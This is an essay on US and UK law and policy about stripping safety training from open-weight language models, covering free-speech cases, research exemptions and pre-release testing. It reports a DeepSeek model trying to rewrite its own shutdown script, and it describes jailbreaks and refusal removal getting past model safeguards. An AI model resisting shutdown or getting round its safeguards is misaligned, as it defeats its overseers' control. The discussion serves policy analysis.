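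A law that applies regardless of what speech communicates is *content-neutral*, and courts usually apply *intermediate scrutiny* to it. The government must have a substantial goal other than suppressing expression, and the law must not restrict substantially more speech than that goal requires. The DVD law met this test because protecting copyrighted films was a substantial goal and the magazine had suggested no milder way to stop instant worldwide copying. A law that restricts speech because of its content normally faces *strict scrutiny*, a much harder test that requires the government to have a compelling goal and use the least restrictive means of achieving it.

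### Whether weights are speech

None of these cases concerned a language model, and Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they don't extend to one. Even an expert can't read billions of weights without running the model or analysing it by computer, and people share weights mainly to make machines work. Rozenshtein borrows an analogy from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but if that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also conclude that sharing weights is conduct, but they treat a model's output as a separate question.

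By contrast, Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that a language model is an encoded collection of human speech, and that the people who choose its training text make editorial judgements, which the Supreme Court protects. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC. Paradis adds that a digital image, like a model, is unreadable until a program decodes it.

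The comparison with images is weaker than it looks because a model can produce contradictory answers that nobody chose, while decoding an image returns a specific picture that somebody selected. Paradis concedes that models generally don't convey particular ideas the way a sentence does, but replies that existing law does not require this. The editorial argument also fits training a model better than stripping its safety training, since abliteration involves few choices about content.

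Much of the 2026 writing that defends AI on free-speech grounds is about a model's answers, where the case for protection is stronger. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that many outputs are protected speech. The first court to face the question was hearing a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. It said in 2025 that it was "not prepared" to decide, and the case settled. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticises that ruling and argues that courts should apply ordinary free-speech principles even when the facts are tragic.

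If the Constitution protects people's access to a model's answers, it may indirectly limit bans on weights. Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using the model, just as the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game. But most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights. This argument works well for ordinary models but less well for stripped ones, because the main hosted models refuse some of the requests that stripped models would answer, and a distribution ban would also stop companies from selling access to a model that doesn't refuse them.

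A recent ruling on 3D-printed guns makes it harder to claim that all code is speech. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed residents computer files for printing firearms. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a unanimous Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use (Krause, 2026). The court dismissed the challenge because the gun company had not described its files in enough detail to show whether they were expressive. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes the decision's new five-factor test for sorting expressive code from functional code.

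Under that approach, a person who publishes a stripped model would probably have to explain how people use the weights to communicate. A researcher who shares them so that colleagues can check a finding has a better answer than a company that sells access. The law may change soon. In August 2026 the gun company asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates is covered "without more", and in September the court directed New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

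### How far the skeleton key comparison goes

DeCSS unlocked encrypted films regardless of their subject, but a model's refusals cover particular subjects, and the government would want to ban stripping because of what the model then writes. A challenger could therefore argue that the ban regulates content and should face strict scrutiny. The government would answer that it is regulating a dangerous capability, regardless of what opinions the model expresses. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

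The Second Circuit's distinction between programs and recipes also supports both sides. A stripped model produces an answer at a click, but a plan for making a weapon is a recipe that someone still has to follow. Hacking is closer to the DVD case, because a model that can write exploits could also run them if someone connected it to suitable tools. So the argument for regulating function may be strongest for cyberattacks, even though a biological weapon could do far more damage.

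The court in the DVD case also relied on the right of property owners to lock up what they own. DeepSeek's licence lets people alter their copies of DeepSeek-R1, so the government would have to justify a ban on public safety grounds instead, and under the test in *Junger* it would need evidence. No documented attack yet shows that it would have failed without a stripped model, though judges often defer to the government's predictions about national security. Incomplete enforcement would probably not invalidate a ban, since the court upheld the DVD order even though hundreds of websites had begun posting DeCSS by the end of 1999.

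These arguments apply differently to each thing a ban might forbid:

- **Publishing a paper** has the strongest protection. Even the State Department eventually conceded that its rules did not restrict Bernstein's paper, and Fletcher considered a plain-English version of the code closer to the heart of the First Amendment than the code itself. Courts have upheld punishments for teaching people to build explosives or break tax law, but a paper explaining why refusals fail is very different from that. Researchers might still hesitate. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* recalls that Edward Felten, a professor who had broken the protection on digital music, faced a threat of liability for presenting the findings.
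- **Publishing a stripping tool** is speech if the tool is in source code, but *Corley* suggests that a narrow ban on distributing it could survive. Links are a little safer. The trial judge in *Corley* required clear and convincing proof that the person linking knew the program was there, knew it was unlawful to offer it, and meant to spread it. The appeals court upheld the order without deciding whether the test had to be so strict.
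- **Publishing stripped weights** has a weaker claim than publishing source code, because hardly anyone reads weights. It may have some protection if the release is itself a protest. Rozenshtein allows for this, but thinks the government would still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the message and restricted no more speech than necessary.
- **Altering a model in private** has the weakest claim as speech, since nobody else receives anything. The Second Circuit said that a programmer's communication with a computer is "never protected". The owner could rely instead on the right to read. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films at home, though it later let states ban possession of child sexual abuse images.

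### Fair warning

A criminal law can also fail because it is too vague. Under the usual test, which Krause applied, a law is too vague if an ordinary person can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that it encourages the police to pick on people they dislike. New Jersey's law passed this test because it named a particular function, programming a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. It didn't matter that some files might be hard to classify, because a law is vague when it is unclear what fact the prosecutor has to prove, not merely when that fact is hard to prove.

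By this standard, a ban would not fail just because a model's refusal score varies between tests. A bigger problem is that the broad ban drafted earlier does not define "harmful", so a judge could not tell whether the word covers erotic fiction, medical advice or insults. The distribution ban has the same defect. The narrow ban is much clearer because it names the harms it covers.

### What happened to DeepSeek's refusals

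Leaving harm undefined is also a political problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as harmful, and the obvious candidate is the company that trained the model. That could be a bad choice. DeepSeek-R1, for example, avoided some subjects that the Chinese government censors and gave pro-government answers on others. Paradis notes that China's rules require AI systems to adhere to "socialist core values" and prohibit output that incites secession.

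In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released an altered version of R1 called R1 1776. According to eWeek, the name stands for freedom of information. Perplexity had trained the model further to answer questions it used to avoid. The company said it could not use R1's reasoning properly without doing so. The censorship also affected ordinary business questions. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's share price.

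Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test with more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which people and language models judged how often the new version evaded a question or gave a sanitised answer. Perplexity calls the result "unbiased", which overstates it, because the company chose which subjects to correct and what counted as a good answer. Still, replacing a government's line on Taiwan with a more open answer is hard to call a public danger.

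If a law banned removing any refusal that a developer had trained into a model, Perplexity's removal of Chinese censorship would be a crime. An American legislature is unlikely to intend that. Even if "harmful" excluded political questions, the broad ban might still apply to Perplexity if its training had accidentally made the model less likely to refuse requests about weapons.

Weidmann's objection goes much further. He describes his tool as "fully automatic censorship removal", and it does not distinguish a refusal to discuss Taiwan from a refusal to help with a nerve agent. Reboot's *AI Alignment Is Censorship* likewise argues that all safety training is censorship because it controls content, no matter who does it. It imagines a parent who asks a model for advice about a queer child and is scolded for requesting harmful material.

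Calling safety training censorship stretches the word. A company that trains its model to refuse does not stop anyone from using a different model or finding the information elsewhere. The objection is much stronger against a ban on removing that training, because the state would punish people for undoing the company's choice. A developer could also change what was illegal by changing its training, without any vote. The law against breaking DVD copy protection gives private locks legal force too, but those locks protect films that the studios own, while a refusal restricts what users can do with their own copies of a model.

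Better technology could protect censorship even without a ban. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann argue, in a paper discussed in LMU's *The other side of AI safety*, that techniques for aligning models with chosen values can also be used for censorship and manipulation. A tamper-resistant safeguard that worked perfectly could preserve DeepSeek's refusals to discuss Taiwan as well as its refusals to help with weapons. Nobody could then remove the censorship, as Perplexity did to make R1 1776.

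### Naming the harm instead

Lawmakers could answer much of this concern by listing the harms that protected safeguards must prevent. The law would then protect a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent, whether the developer was American or Chinese, but not a refusal to discuss Taiwan. The legislature would choose in public which refusals to protect, and voters could object. Weidmann might still complain that a small group was deciding what everyone may ask, but any criminal law involves a small group deciding what everyone may do.

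The reply is weaker for borderline questions in each subject. A law protecting "refusals about biological weapons" might also protect refusals of harmless biology questions. The law should cover only refusals that prevent meaningful help with a weapon. Developers would still influence how courts interpreted "meaningful help", because they write many of the tests for it.

Removing a model's political refusals may also remove refusals that the law protects. A company like Perplexity could test for this and train the missing refusals back in, but a hobbyist using an automated tool probably wouldn't. The law would therefore discourage some people from removing even the refusals it wasn't meant to protect.

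A rule described as harm prevention can still be used to censor. China's government could say that its restrictions prevent harm to national unity, and a later American legislature could add "extremism" or "misinformation" to its own list of harms. Harm prevention is a convincing defense of a ban only if the list is short and limited to serious physical harm or damage to critical systems.

A law with such a list would protect refusals about nerve agents but not about Taiwan. That distinguishes speech by subject, so a court is more likely to apply strict scrutiny. Protecting every refusal would restrict far more speech and give legal force to DeepSeek's political choices, though it might look more neutral. The short list is still easier to defend, since preventing mass casualties is about as compelling a goal as a government can have. If the law also required criminal intent, as the narrow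 ban does, it would threaten very little lawful speech. A distribution ban that used the same list but didn't require criminal intent would also restrict researchers, and the government might have to prove that no milder rule would work.

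## How could research be exempted?

The most obvious way to make a ban milder is to exempt research. How broad the exemption must be depends on the offence. Researchers need none under the narrow ban drafted earlier, because they don't intend to commit a mass-casualty crime. The distribution ban would have to let them share stripped weights with other scientists, and the broad ban would have to exempt all of their work, including the stripping itself.

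Other bans already allow for research. They differ mainly in who decides whether somebody is a real researcher, and when. A court can decide after the work is done, a prosecutor before bringing charges, or an official before the work begins. An early decision gives researchers more certainty but takes more of their time.

### Exceptions that depend on purpose

Section 1201, the American ban on breaking copy protection, has contained exceptions for research since 1998. Section 1201(g) covers encryption research. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the researcher must have obtained the encrypted copy lawfully, must need to break the protection to do the research, and must first have made a good-faith effort to get the copyright owner's permission. The research can go ahead even if the owner refuses. According to an outline on the website of USENIX, a computing association, the exemption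 also depends partly on the researcher's qualifications, how they shared the results, and whether they gave them to the owner.

According to Digital Law Online, Congress worried that this might be too narrow for people who test computer security, so it added section 1201(j). That exception requires actual permission from the computer's owner or operator. If a ban on stripping safety training copied it, lawmakers would have to decide whose permission counts. Requiring the developer's permission would have let Z.ai veto Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, while requiring only the computer owner's would let anyone with their own computer authorise themselves.

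These exceptions give sensible results in some cases. In 2000 the trial judge in the DVD case refused to treat *2600* magazine as an encryption researcher, because it had posted DeCSS publicly and made no effort to ask the studios or report to them. But honest researchers have trouble relying on an exception that a court applies afterwards. In 2005 J. Alex Halderman, then a graduate student at Princeton, found that copy-protection software on Sony BMG music CDs left customers' computers open to attack. He delayed publishing for several weeks while he consulted lawyers about section 1201. In 2017 the Copyright Office itself urged Congress to consider relaxing the permission rule.

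### Exemptions by petition

The Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions every three years, on the Copyright Office's advice. Petitioners must show that section 1201 hinders lawful uses or is likely to, and the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) asks for enough evidence to show this is more likely than not. An exemption allows anyone who fits its terms to break the protection, but not to supply others with the tools to do so. Security researchers first won a broad exemption in 2015, 17 years after the law passed.

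In the 2024 round, AI researchers asked for an exemption to study the trustworthiness of AI systems, including their harmful and biased output. The Justice Department and some members of Congress also called for legal protection. The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption that October, and the Librarian agreed. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* notes that the office disagreed with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which it must consult.

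The U.S. Copyright Office's main reason against an exemption, given in its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), was that one would not help the researchers. They had described opening new accounts after a company banned them, spacing out their requests to stay under a limit, and writing jailbreak prompts. None of this seemed to the office to amount to breaking an access control. The obstacle was the companies' power to close accounts, which they would keep with or without an exemption.

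The office also considered fine-tuning. It thought safety training was unlikely to count as an effective control on access, partly because Qi and colleagues had found that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally degrade safety training. If so, stripping an open-weight model probably doesn't violate section 1201. Courts don't have to agree, though, and the office was looking mostly at hosted models. Its reasoning also helps sellers of stripped models as much as it helps researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the reasoning but pointed out that researchers still had no exemption. If a new law expressly protected refusals, researchers could no longer rely on the office's reasoning either.

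A petition process like this would suit AI research badly. The 2024 round took 16 months from the opening notice to the recommendation, and in that time Meta released Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Petitioners also have to prove that the law is deterring them, which is hard because abandoned research leaves little evidence. The AI researchers cited a study by a team that had cut short its tests of a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu for fear of suspension but hadn't mentioned section 1201. They also cited a writer whom the image-generation company Midjourney had banned twice, but the writer had opened two more accounts and finished the project.

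### Restraint by prosecutors

In May 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy covers people who test in a way designed to avoid harm and who use what they learn mainly to make devices, services or their users safer. It excludes people who look for flaws to extort money from the owner.

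The policy doesn't require researchers to file anything or to have a job or degree. But it gives them no right they can enforce in court. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it as quickly as the department dropped its diesel cases. There is little direct evidence of what the policy has changed.

It also covers only security, and much AI research is about something else. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists discrimination, inaccuracy and toxic output among the problems that existing protections may leave out. An exemption only for "security research" might not cover Fafuła's study of share predictions or much of the work on how refusals operate.

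### Testers chosen by ministers

Britain is setting up a scheme to approve testers in advance. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers can authorise people to test whether a system produces child sexual abuse images or certain other obscene material, and can give them a defence to crimes they might commit in doing so. Testers need this defence because a system that fails the test produces an illegal image. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes companies as legally blocked from such testing, or at significant legal risk. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that would like to do this testing, made the same complaint about its own position in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025).

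Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, make breaking them a crime punishable by a fine, charge fees for the authorisation, and withdraw it. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities as possible testers. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), the government also planned a group of experts to oversee data security, the risk of leaks and the welfare of testers, who may have to look at abuse images.

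The scheme does not appear to be in operation yet. The government announced it on 12 November 2025, and the power to write the detailed rules came into force on 29 June 2026, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Parliament has to approve those rules, and ministers do not seem to have made any by early December. Making the images is already a crime, so a child protection charity that wanted to start testing when the government announced the scheme has waited more than a year.

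The Act also contains a defence for people who handle an image generator to prevent, detect or investigate crime. They don't need a minister's approval, but they have to prove their purpose in court. Neither defence would help someone who tests whether a language model will explain how to make explosives.

### Registered researchers and premises

Under American drug law, both the researcher and the place need a license. A scientist must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration to study a drug in Schedule I, the most restricted class, which includes heroin and LSD. The application includes a research plan, the scientist's qualifications, the amount of the drug and the security arrangements. Health officials judge the plan and the scientist. The scientist may publish the results freely but pass the drug only to people who also have permission to study it.

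That approach would suit stripped weights because it separates the findings from the dangerous material, but registration can be slow. Nora Volkow, then director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told Congress in 2020 that researchers reported waiting more than a year for a new registration. In 2025 Congress created a faster route for certain studies, mostly ones with federal backing. Scientists who already have a suitable registration can start 30 days after giving notice, and the Drug Enforcement Administration must act on other applications within 45 days.

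The reports don't show how much research the delays prevented. But a year's wait would probably do more damage in AI research than in LSD research, because a leading open-weight model, unlike LSD, goes out of date.

The case for licensing is also weaker for weights than for drugs. LSD is hard to make, but anyone can download an ordinary open-weight model and strip its safety training for a few dollars. Locking up a researcher's copy protects the public only if other people can't easily make their own.

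### Promises from companies

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. A promise not to sue would not have removed that threat.

Some companies have since moved in this direction. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that let outsiders report flaws to companies, launched a standard promise for AI research in January. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety and abuse problems that don't count as security flaws. Anthropic invites researchers to report jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne.

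Adoption may be slow. HackerOne has offered a similar promise for ordinary software since 2022. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) looked at the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account in May 2026 and found that 171 (29%) had adopted the promise.

Companies' promises not to sue researchers or close their accounts do little to protect people who strip models. A company can waive its own right to sue, but it can't excuse a crime, and someone who alters a downloaded model has no account to lose. The promises would matter most for a model like Llama, whose licence terms forbid users to remove safety measures.

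### The schemes compared

None of these schemes was designed for model weights, so the fourth column of the table also covers the item each scheme restricts, such as a tool or a drug.

| Scheme | Who qualifies | What they file | What they may share | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1201(g) and (j) | Anyone working in good faith, though training counts under (g) | Nothing, but they must seek permission under (g) or have it under (j) | Results, if they share them responsibly; under (g), tools with collaborators | The researcher proves that the exception applies |
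| Three-yearly exemptions | Anyone who fits the terms | A petition with evidence; nothing afterwards | Results, but not tools | The petitioner proves the need, and later users prove that they fit |
| US Justice Department policy | Anyone doing good-faith security research | Nothing | Results that mainly serve safety or security | Prosecutors decide, and researchers can't enforce the policy |
| UK authorised testing | People whom ministers authorise | Whatever the rules require, possibly with a fee | Whatever the conditions allow | Probably the tester, by producing the authorisation |
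| Schedule I registration | Approved researchers at approved premises | A research plan and security details | Results freely; the drug only with others who have permission | The researcher produces the registration |
| Company promises | Anyone who follows the company's rules | Usually a report of the flaw | Results, often after a delay; weights only if the licence allows it | The company judges good faith |

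A second table applies each design to four people, supposing that a ban on stripping had copied it.

| Design | University laboratory | Unaffiliated researcher | Student abroad | Seller of a "red-teaming tool" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose exception | Covered | Probably covered, if experienced | Probably covered, but not under the law at home | Not covered for sales to strangers |
| Exemption by petition | Covered once somebody wins one | Covered on the same terms | Covered, but not under the law at home | Not covered |
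| Prosecutors' policy | Very likely safe | Probably safe | Probably safe from American prosecutors only | Uncertain |
| Authorised testers | Could apply | Unlikely to be chosen | Very unlikely to be chosen | Not covered unless authorised to sell |
| Registration | Covered after a wait | Hard without secure premises | Not covered without approved premises | Would need permission as a supplier |
| Company promise | Safe from that company only | Safe from that company only | Safe from that company only | Not covered |

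A university would do well under almost any form of exemption because it has qualified staff, lawyers and secure rooms. An unaffiliated researcher, as Arditi was in 2024, would do much worse if officials chose which institutions to exempt. A student outside the United States has to consider two legal systems. Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2020) warns security researchers that American liability can reach work done mainly in another country if it affects people or equipment in the United States.

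A seller who labels a stripped model as a research tool is hard to deal with because the label may be partly true, since some customers test security for a living. HackerOne's *Safe harbor* excludes research done for extortion, but a company that only wants subscribers isn't extorting anyone. Judging the seller by its conduct is easier, because it supplies a stripped model to strangers. Section 1201(g) handles the comparable case fairly well, since it lets researchers give their tools to collaborators but not to the public.

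### A draft exemption

A workable exemption could use a purpose test for ordinary models and add registration only for the most capable ones. This draft is for the broad ban:

> A person does not commit an offence by altering, keeping or using a model to study how models behave, test a safeguard or measure what a model can do. The person must write down this purpose before starting, take reasonable care that nobody else obtains the altered model, and not use it to commit another crime. They do not need a degree, an employer or the developer's permission. If the original is on the public list of *advanced* models, they must also tell the registrar who will hold the altered model, where and for how long, and may begin after 10 working days unless the registrar objects in writing and gives reasons. If the original is on the public list of *restricted* models, or if the person trains any model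 further to help with mass-casualty weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, the altered model must stay in an approved facility. Anyone with suitable skills may apply to use a facility, and the registrar must decide within 30 days. A person may publish findings and methods, but may not post altered weights publicly or sell access to them. They may give altered weights only to a named person who is also exempt, and must record the transfer. Weights that must stay in a facility may go only to another approved facility. If asked, the registrar must say in advance whether planned work is exempt, and prosecutors may not charge a person who relied on the answer. A person may appeal to a court against any objection or refusal. If the accused produces some evidence that the exemption applies, the prosecution must prove that it does not.

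Under the distribution ban, only the rules on sharing weights would matter.

A public testing body such as CAISI could keep the lists, so that researchers wouldn't have to judge for themselves how dangerous a model is. It should consider how much a stripped copy would add to what people can already get. Anthropic makes this comparison in a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, using the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would now score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The testing body could similarly remove models from the lists as other models caught up with them.

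One awkward result is that if a developer released a very capable model without refusals, the conditions on every comparable model would loosen, because stripping those would add little to what was already available. But strict rules for researchers wouldn't remove the unrestricted model. A more practical problem is that the testing body would need time to assess each release, and anyone could strip a new model under the lightest conditions until the assessment was finished.

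Under this draft, universities and unaffiliated researchers follow the same rules. Either could strip an 8-billion-parameter model of its safety training as soon as they had written down their reason. Unaffiliated researchers could also apply to work on a restricted model, but that right would be of little use if only universities could afford the facility, so the government would have to pay for some places.

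This law wouldn't restrict the student abroad from using ordinary models, and the student could perhaps work in a facility remotely. But the registrar can't inspect a flat in another country, and might reasonably object to the student using an advanced model unless a local university held the copy.

The seller is not exempt, whatever it calls the product. It could still test its customers' models itself and sell them the findings. A firm that wants a stripped model to break into its clients' systems isn't exempt either, because it isn't doing research on models. The broad ban would need a separate exception for such firms.

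The rule on weights would hinder some research. Fafuła studied abliterated models that a supplier had already published, and under this rule would have needed to find an exempt person willing to send them. But other researchers could usually repeat a study by applying its published method to the original model, which anyone could still download.

### A loophole for everyone else

Supporters of a ban could object that this exemption would leave little of it enforceable, because anyone can write "refusal research" in a notebook and prosecutors would then have to disprove it. That is largely true for people who strip ordinary models in private. But the police would rarely find them anyway, and the note would not protect someone who used the model for fraud. The exemption is much stricter about distribution, since it doesn't cover the accounts that post stripped models for everyone, and those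 accounts provide most of the downloads.

Leaks are a more serious worry. If each of $n$ people holding a stripped model has an independent chance $p$ of letting a copy out in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each holder had a 1% chance of a leak each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak within a year would be about 87% with 200 holders and about 5% with five facilities. A single leak could be enough to spread the model widely.

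This is a good reason to keep the most dangerous copies in a few places, but not to lock up every stripped model. If anyone can strip the public original at home, a leak of the researcher's copy adds little risk. A leak would matter much more for a model like the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained on specialist biology material, which an outsider would struggle to reproduce. The draft therefore sends models with such training to a facility even if the original is on neither list.

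### A deterrent to honest researchers

Researchers could object that the exemption leaves them exposed to a criminal law, and that many would avoid the research as a result. A university's lawyers might read the five paragraphs and decide that the safest policy is not to strip anything. New America's *Cybersecurity Research Shouldn't Be A Crime* describes good-faith security researchers working in fear of legal threats, lawsuits and criminal penalties. People without an employer to pay for a lawyer would probably give up first, and they have done some of the most useful work on refusals. A government could also obstruct embarrassing research by putting a model on the restricted list.

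The deadlines, appeals and advance answers in the draft are meant to reduce this fear. They might also help the scheme survive a constitutional challenge, since the appeals court in Bernstein's case faulted a licensing scheme that lacked such limits. But investigators can still seize someone's computer and cause months of worry, even if prosecutors never bring a charge.

Nobody knows how many researchers would give up their research. The evidence of chilling effects comes mostly from anecdotes like Halderman's, and in 2024 the Copyright Office wasn't persuaded that section 1201 had hindered the AI studies it considered. The Office's conclusion is only mildly reassuring, because the broad ban would plainly forbid stripping, while section 1201 probably doesn't.

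Lawmakers could close much of the loophole by making defendants prove that they had a research purpose, as Britain does with people who say they handled image generators to prevent crime. That would make honest researchers more cautious and catch few additional criminals, since stripping done in private would be no easier to detect.

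## Would other rules do more?

Few companies train capable models or rent out the hardware to run them, so rules aimed at those companies would be easier to enforce than a ban on stripping. Such rules could also deal with models that rarely refuse harmful requests in the first place.

### Making developers strip their own models

The director of Tech Against Terrorism proposes that developers try to remove a leading model's safeguards before publishing its weights, and then publish the results. If the safeguards can be removed and the model is very capable, he thinks the right response may be a controlled release or no release.

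He knew of no major open-weight release that had come with such a test. OpenAI came close in August 2025, when Wallace and colleagues published the results of their attack on gpt-oss. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes similar work on Inkling, the American startup's open-weight model. Four outside organisations tested it, and the company fine-tuned it to see how much harm it could do. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

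One objection to testing whether an open-weight model's safeguards hold is that the result is already known, since people who run the model themselves can get around them, as CAISI noted when it assessed GLM-5.2. Measuring what the model can do once its safety training is stripped is more useful. It would also expose a dangerous model that rarely refused requests to begin with.

Publishing the results in full would help other people repeat the best attack. The developer could give the method only to a regulator, but then outsiders couldn't check how hard the developer had tried to strip the model. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to remove the safety training clumsily, because a damaged model looks safer in tests, so independent testers would need to repeat the work.

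DeepSeek adopted a weaker, voluntary version on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will now approve the release of weights separately from the launch of a hosted service. It will compare each new model with its rivals in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The conditions depend on the result:

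- If the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek can release the weights under its standard procedures.
- If it matches or beats that model but not the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test the model without guardrails and get approval from its ethics committee.
- If it reaches the level of the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek must also document a safety margin below critical thresholds.

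"Without guardrails" here means with the filters on DeepSeek's servers turned off. About a week earlier, the evaluator Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them. Turning off the filters doesn't remove the refusals trained into the weights, so tests run this way could still understate what a stripped copy would do. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed limits, and it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the most capable models.

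Because models are compared with their rivals, the standard keeps changing. A model that needs the committee's approval in March could be released under standard procedures in April if another company published a stronger one in between. This makes sense for a single release, but it rewards developers for waiting until somebody else takes the risk.

### Tests that a model has to pass

A government could forbid the release of models that fail safety tests. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and *alignment* (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). Amodei welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

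Testing models before release could prevent people from stripping a dangerous model at home, something a ban on stripping can't do, by keeping the model's weights from becoming public. The test would also apply to a model whose developer never taught it to refuse.

How much testing would restrict open release depends on whether testers remove a model's refusals first. If they leave the refusals in place, a dangerous model could pass, and someone could remove them the next day. If they remove them first, a model capable of serious harm would fail no matter how carefully its developer had trained it to refuse. Removing them first is the better test, but it would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, unless developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of them. It would also hinder some research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points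 out that certain safety research, including some of the institute's own, needs access to weights.

A national testing law also has a large gap, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. Without an agreement with China, American testers may be too late. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished assessing it 22 days later.

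### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

A milder rule would require developers to delay releasing a model's weights, which Z.ai has tried voluntarily. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai explains on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability had developed faster than it expected. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working exploits, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

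The delay lets defenders use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have it. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. The delay also keeps the weights from people who would strip the model's safety training at home, but only until it ends.

Two weeks is very short, since many organisations take longer to install a fix that already exists. The startup Abliteration launched its stripped version of GLM-5.3 on 31 August, 17 days after Z.ai's announcement. The extra work on safeguards doesn't seem to have achieved much either, since Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques in at least 64% of their simulated tests. Z.ai's download page lists many capability scores but no results from the safety evaluation.

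A longer delay would help defenders more, but it would also hurt the developer more. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model in December 2026. A compulsory six-month wait would widen that gap to about nine months. A delay also works better against hacking than against biological threats, because a company can fix software in days, while a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute.

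*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the companies' best hacking models. Thinking Machines Lab suggests a middle option, in which a developer starts with monitored access and widens it in stages, each time choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. This is more sensible than a fixed date, but a developer that earns money from hosted access might never find the evidence sufficient.

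### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Rules that keep weights private, even temporarily, face strong opposition from industry. In July 2026, amid reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft organised an open letter defending open-weight models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei's statement came out three days after the letter (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

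The signatories argue that open weights create competition among model developers and also among cloud companies, chipmakers and application makers. Customers can adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier. Amodei agrees with much of this and says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He adds that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

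The signatories and Amodei disagree about whether broad access to advanced models helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories admit that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that many independent teams will find more flaws than a few companies can. Amodei replies that broad access could just as easily favour attackers. He worries that in biology, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years.

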